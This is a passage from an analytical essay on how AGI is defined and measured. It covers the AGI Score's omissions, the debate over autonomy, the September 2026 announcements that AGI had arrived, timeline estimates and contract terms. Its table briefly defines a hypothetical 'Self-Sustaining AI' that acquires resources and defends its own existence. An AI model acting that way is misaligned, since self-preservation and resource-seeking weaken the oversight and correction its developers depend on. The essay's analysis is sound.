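Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that a full AGI Score would show that a system is generally competent. They set out to measure the mind rather than the body, though the robot trials make that distinction harder to draw, and they leave economic usefulness to other work. They also define other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, and three of these involve abilities that the checklist omits.

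| Kind of AI | Definition | Omitted abilities it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operates on its own indefinitely, acquires resources and defends its existence | Autonomy and long-horizon planning |
| Recursive AI | Does all of AI research and development without human input | Long-horizon planning and choosing what to work on |
| Replacement AI | Does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones | Motor skill, among others |

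The omissions are therefore at least partly deliberate. But these categories describe extremes, and ordinary competence falls between them and AGI. Someone who notices that a report is due and writes it without a reminder shows initiative, but this doesn't involve defending their own existence. A system that did physical and self-directed work as well as an average person, at the same cost, would exceed the definition of AGI without fitting any of the three categories.

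Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give the broadest defence of the omissions in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They argue that language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the middle is gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the lower two.

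Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted as people do, but write that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a model to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and people confuse it with intelligence because humans have both. They also argue that intelligence does not require a body, since people would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence.

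Agency can also be a design choice. A developer can put the same model in a chat window, where it waits for questions, or in a harness that keeps it working. Developers have good safety reasons to make a system wait, and it would be odd to call the system less intelligent for waiting. DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework grades autonomy separately from capability and generality. Brockman told Stratechery that human oversight and control must last forever, which is easier to reconcile with a definition that doesn't require autonomy.

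Finally, some of the omitted abilities lack good tests, as DeepMind acknowledged when it offered prizes for new tests. Giving points for an ability nobody can measure would only make a checklist seem more complete. This is a good reason not to score the ability, but a weaker reason to leave it off the checklist, since a grader could mark it as untested. The system's score would then be incomplete rather than 100%.

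### The case for requiring autonomy

OpenAI's definition of AGI includes autonomy. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Earlier uses of the term also went beyond answering questions. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors, suggested the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book described AGI as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", which is close to metacognition and executive control. Given this history, many readers will probably take "AGI" to include abilities that the AGI Score leaves out, though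 the history doesn't settle how people should use the term now.

The design-choice argument is sound for initiative, but not for the ability to choose goals well. A developer can decide whether a system acts without a request, but deciding that it should choose sensible goals doesn't give it that ability. Luna took initiative, as instructed, but set its priorities badly. A definition of AGI could exclude whether a system has permission to act and still include how well it sets priorities when it acts.

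Several philosophers and other readers objected to the *Nature* commentary in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that comparing a model to the Oracle doesn't address this. He also pointed out that Hawking, unlike a brain in a vat, had a body and made his own decisions. Daniel Story noted that the commentary starts from a definition based on almost all human cognitive tasks, then rejects a body requirement as biased towards humans.

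Tim Maudlin objected that good answers are stronger evidence of intelligence when they come from a person than when they come from a machine that engineers built to produce them. In the same way, a quick look is enough to identify a real apple in a grocery store, unless the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Chen and colleagues think it unfair to demand more evidence from machines. Maudlin's point is more useful for deciding what a full AGI Score certifies, because only a human's score comes with background knowledge about what else the test-taker can do.

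The two sides are partly arguing about different conclusions, one about intelligence and the other about general competence. The Oracle is a good argument that something can be intelligent without initiative, but an oracle that speaks only when asked could not run a shop. Even if Chen and colleagues are right about intelligence, a buyer would be mistaken to take a full AGI Score as proof of general competence.

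*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a simpler complaint, that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether prompted performance is enough. Aguilera Briones doesn't argue that AGI must be autonomous, only that a judge should be able to tell whether a definition requires autonomy, excludes it or grades it. On this criterion, Levels of AGI gets the highest of three ratings, while the AGI Score and OpenAI's charter get the middle one. That seems harsh for the charter, which includes the words "highly autonomous", though it doesn't state how much autonomy is enough.

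Prompted performance is evidently enough for a full AGI Score, since a grader sets the tasks, passing them all gives 100%, and Self-Sustaining AI is a separate category. A sentence in the definition could make this explicit. It would be harder to specify how much help a prompt may contain, since long instructions can supply a plan that the system could not have made.

### The claims of September 2026

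When Brockman and Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, they gave no definition, so it is unclear what they were certifying. Brockman came closer to explaining himself. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he told reporters on September 3 that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that future observers might date its arrival to GPT-6 Astra. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that this hadn't happened.

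In a post on September 6, Huang wrote that OpenAI had gone from ChatGPT to Astra in only four years and that AGI had arrived, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on NVIDIA chips. It was his second such announcement that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He may still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to want a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a very poorly defined term and said he had been about to call it an unimportant marketing term.

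A week after Astra's release, AGI Society compared the model's results with the tests researchers have proposed. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, the collection of expert tasks from 55 fields. Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize itself warns against treating this as proof of AGI. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model produced it. OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and check the proof. AGI Society sensibly concludes that abilities spread over several systems shouldn't be credited to a single system.

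Many of the tests on AGI Society's list require abilities that the AGI Score omits. The coffee test requires a machine with a body to work in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to earn a university degree, and the Employment Test requires it to do ordinary human jobs, so both involve months of self-directed work. For the Imitation Game, Alan Turing's test of conversation, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed another test with ten very different tasks, and would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

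Whether the September claims are true therefore depends on the standard. By Chen and colleagues' standard, AGI had arrived before Astra. By the charter's standard, the claim is unproven, because scores on computer-based tasks don't measure the share of all economically valuable work a model can do, and much of that work is physical. Nobody has published an AGI Score for Astra. It might well earn the point GPT-5 missed for moving a mouse pointer, since OpenAI calls it the world's best model for computer use (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Its memory points would depend on whether the grader counts notes as memory.

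Even the phrase "well-educated adult" is ambiguous. Aguilera Briones examined the argument that AI systems are AGI because they outperform such an adult on many tasks. The argument succeeds if many tasks are enough, but it fails if the system has to match the adult in every domain, as Hendrycks and colleagues require. The paper also found that models failed tests of learning efficiency, with a best result of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in a 2025 competition. That finding no longer holds for newer models, but the phrase is still ambiguous.

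### How the definition moves the date

Estimates of when AGI arrives vary by almost a century, largely because they refer to different things.

| What counts | Source of the estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doing things that nobody directly trained the system to do | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, 2023 | Already in 2023 |
| Strong performance in many fields, without a body or autonomy | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Already by February 2026 |
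| An AGI Score above 95% | Khoja, 2025 | 50% chance by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers | Median of expert surveys | 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027 |
| Full automation of labour | Median of expert surveys | 2116 |

The 2023 estimate comes from an essay that Musser discusses in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and he thinks the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. People who share Goertzel's standard would put the date later.

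The two survey medians that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites are older than today's models, so the dates may be far too late. The 69-year gap between them is more informative, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation soon afterwards. The experts may think that a job involves more than its separate tasks, which is also the main objection to a checklist. Or they may have reacted to different wording, in which case neither date deserves much confidence.

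These estimates can't show how many years a robot body would add. Full automation and the experts' definition of "every task" both include physical work, and the other rows come from different people at different times. Moving from the AGI Score to doing every task adds physical work and the requirement to be cheaper and better than workers, and all three could delay the date.

### A full score as a condition in a contract or law

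OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract. According to the public record that Aguilera Briones assembles, the terms in force from 2019 let OpenAI make the initial determination that AGI had arrived. In October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026, they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The public documents don't explain why the companies made these changes.

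A full AGI Score would have been a clearer contract condition than an undefined word, and arguably a better one than a profit target. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The contract would still have put heavy pressure on the grading, because declaring AGI under the 2025 terms would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. OpenAI therefore had a reason to grade generously, and Microsoft had a reason to grade strictly. With a threshold of 100%, a dispute over a single point, such as the one for planning, could have decided the outcome.

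Aguilera Briones distinguishes between legal definitions of AGI for settling disputes and those for triggering precautions. A judge should rarely declare AGI by mistake, but a safety rule can tolerate false alarms because it is meant to prompt early action. A 100% threshold on the AGI Score therefore suits judges better than safety regulators.

Hendrycks and colleagues also define Pandemic AI, which could engineer a new pathogen, and Cyberwarfare AI, which could attack power grids or financial systems. Either could arrive before AGI, so a law that took effect only at a full AGI Score could come too late. A law on autonomous systems would need a measure of autonomy, which the score doesn't provide.

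The September announcements had little practical effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US review Brockman cited is voluntary and that Europe had no check before release.

### Profiles, new domains and separate tests

The simplest remedy is to publish a profile instead of a single number, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but a profile can't show an ability that has no domain. Burnell and colleagues would compare each system's profile with a sample of adults. They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties matches the abilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If scores follow bell curves and every two faculties correlate at 0.5, the share of people above the median in all *n* faculties is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), or 1 in 11 for ten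 faculties. Most adults would therefore be below the median in at least one.

With twelve faculties, the same arithmetic would reduce the share to 1 in 13, and a system that fell short in one of them might still be as well-rounded as most people. If Hendrycks and colleagues added two domains of equal weight to the AGI Score, one for motor skill and one for metacognition and executive control, a system with full marks in the original ten and none in the new ones would score 100 ÷ 120, or 83%. The total would then reflect the omissions, but the new domains would need good tests, and people who think motor skill doesn't belong in a measure of the mind would reject the new score.

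Separate tests of autonomy avoid that argument. A report could state that a system has a full AGI Score, how long it can work without supervision, and how well it chooses its own goals. People who disagree about whether AGI requires autonomy could then use the same report and apply the term "AGI" differently. Burnell and colleagues similarly want tests of complete workflows alongside the cognitive ones, because cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails and workflow tests help decide whether it is ready for a job.

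Separate grades have a practical weakness, because a reasoning score depends mostly on the model but autonomy depends heavily on the harness. Anyone with access to a model can build a new harness. A customer could turn a chatbot graded as purely reactive into an agent by putting it in a loop that tells it to continue. The autonomy grade would therefore have to apply to a particular model and harness, and graders would have to repeat the tests after each major change.
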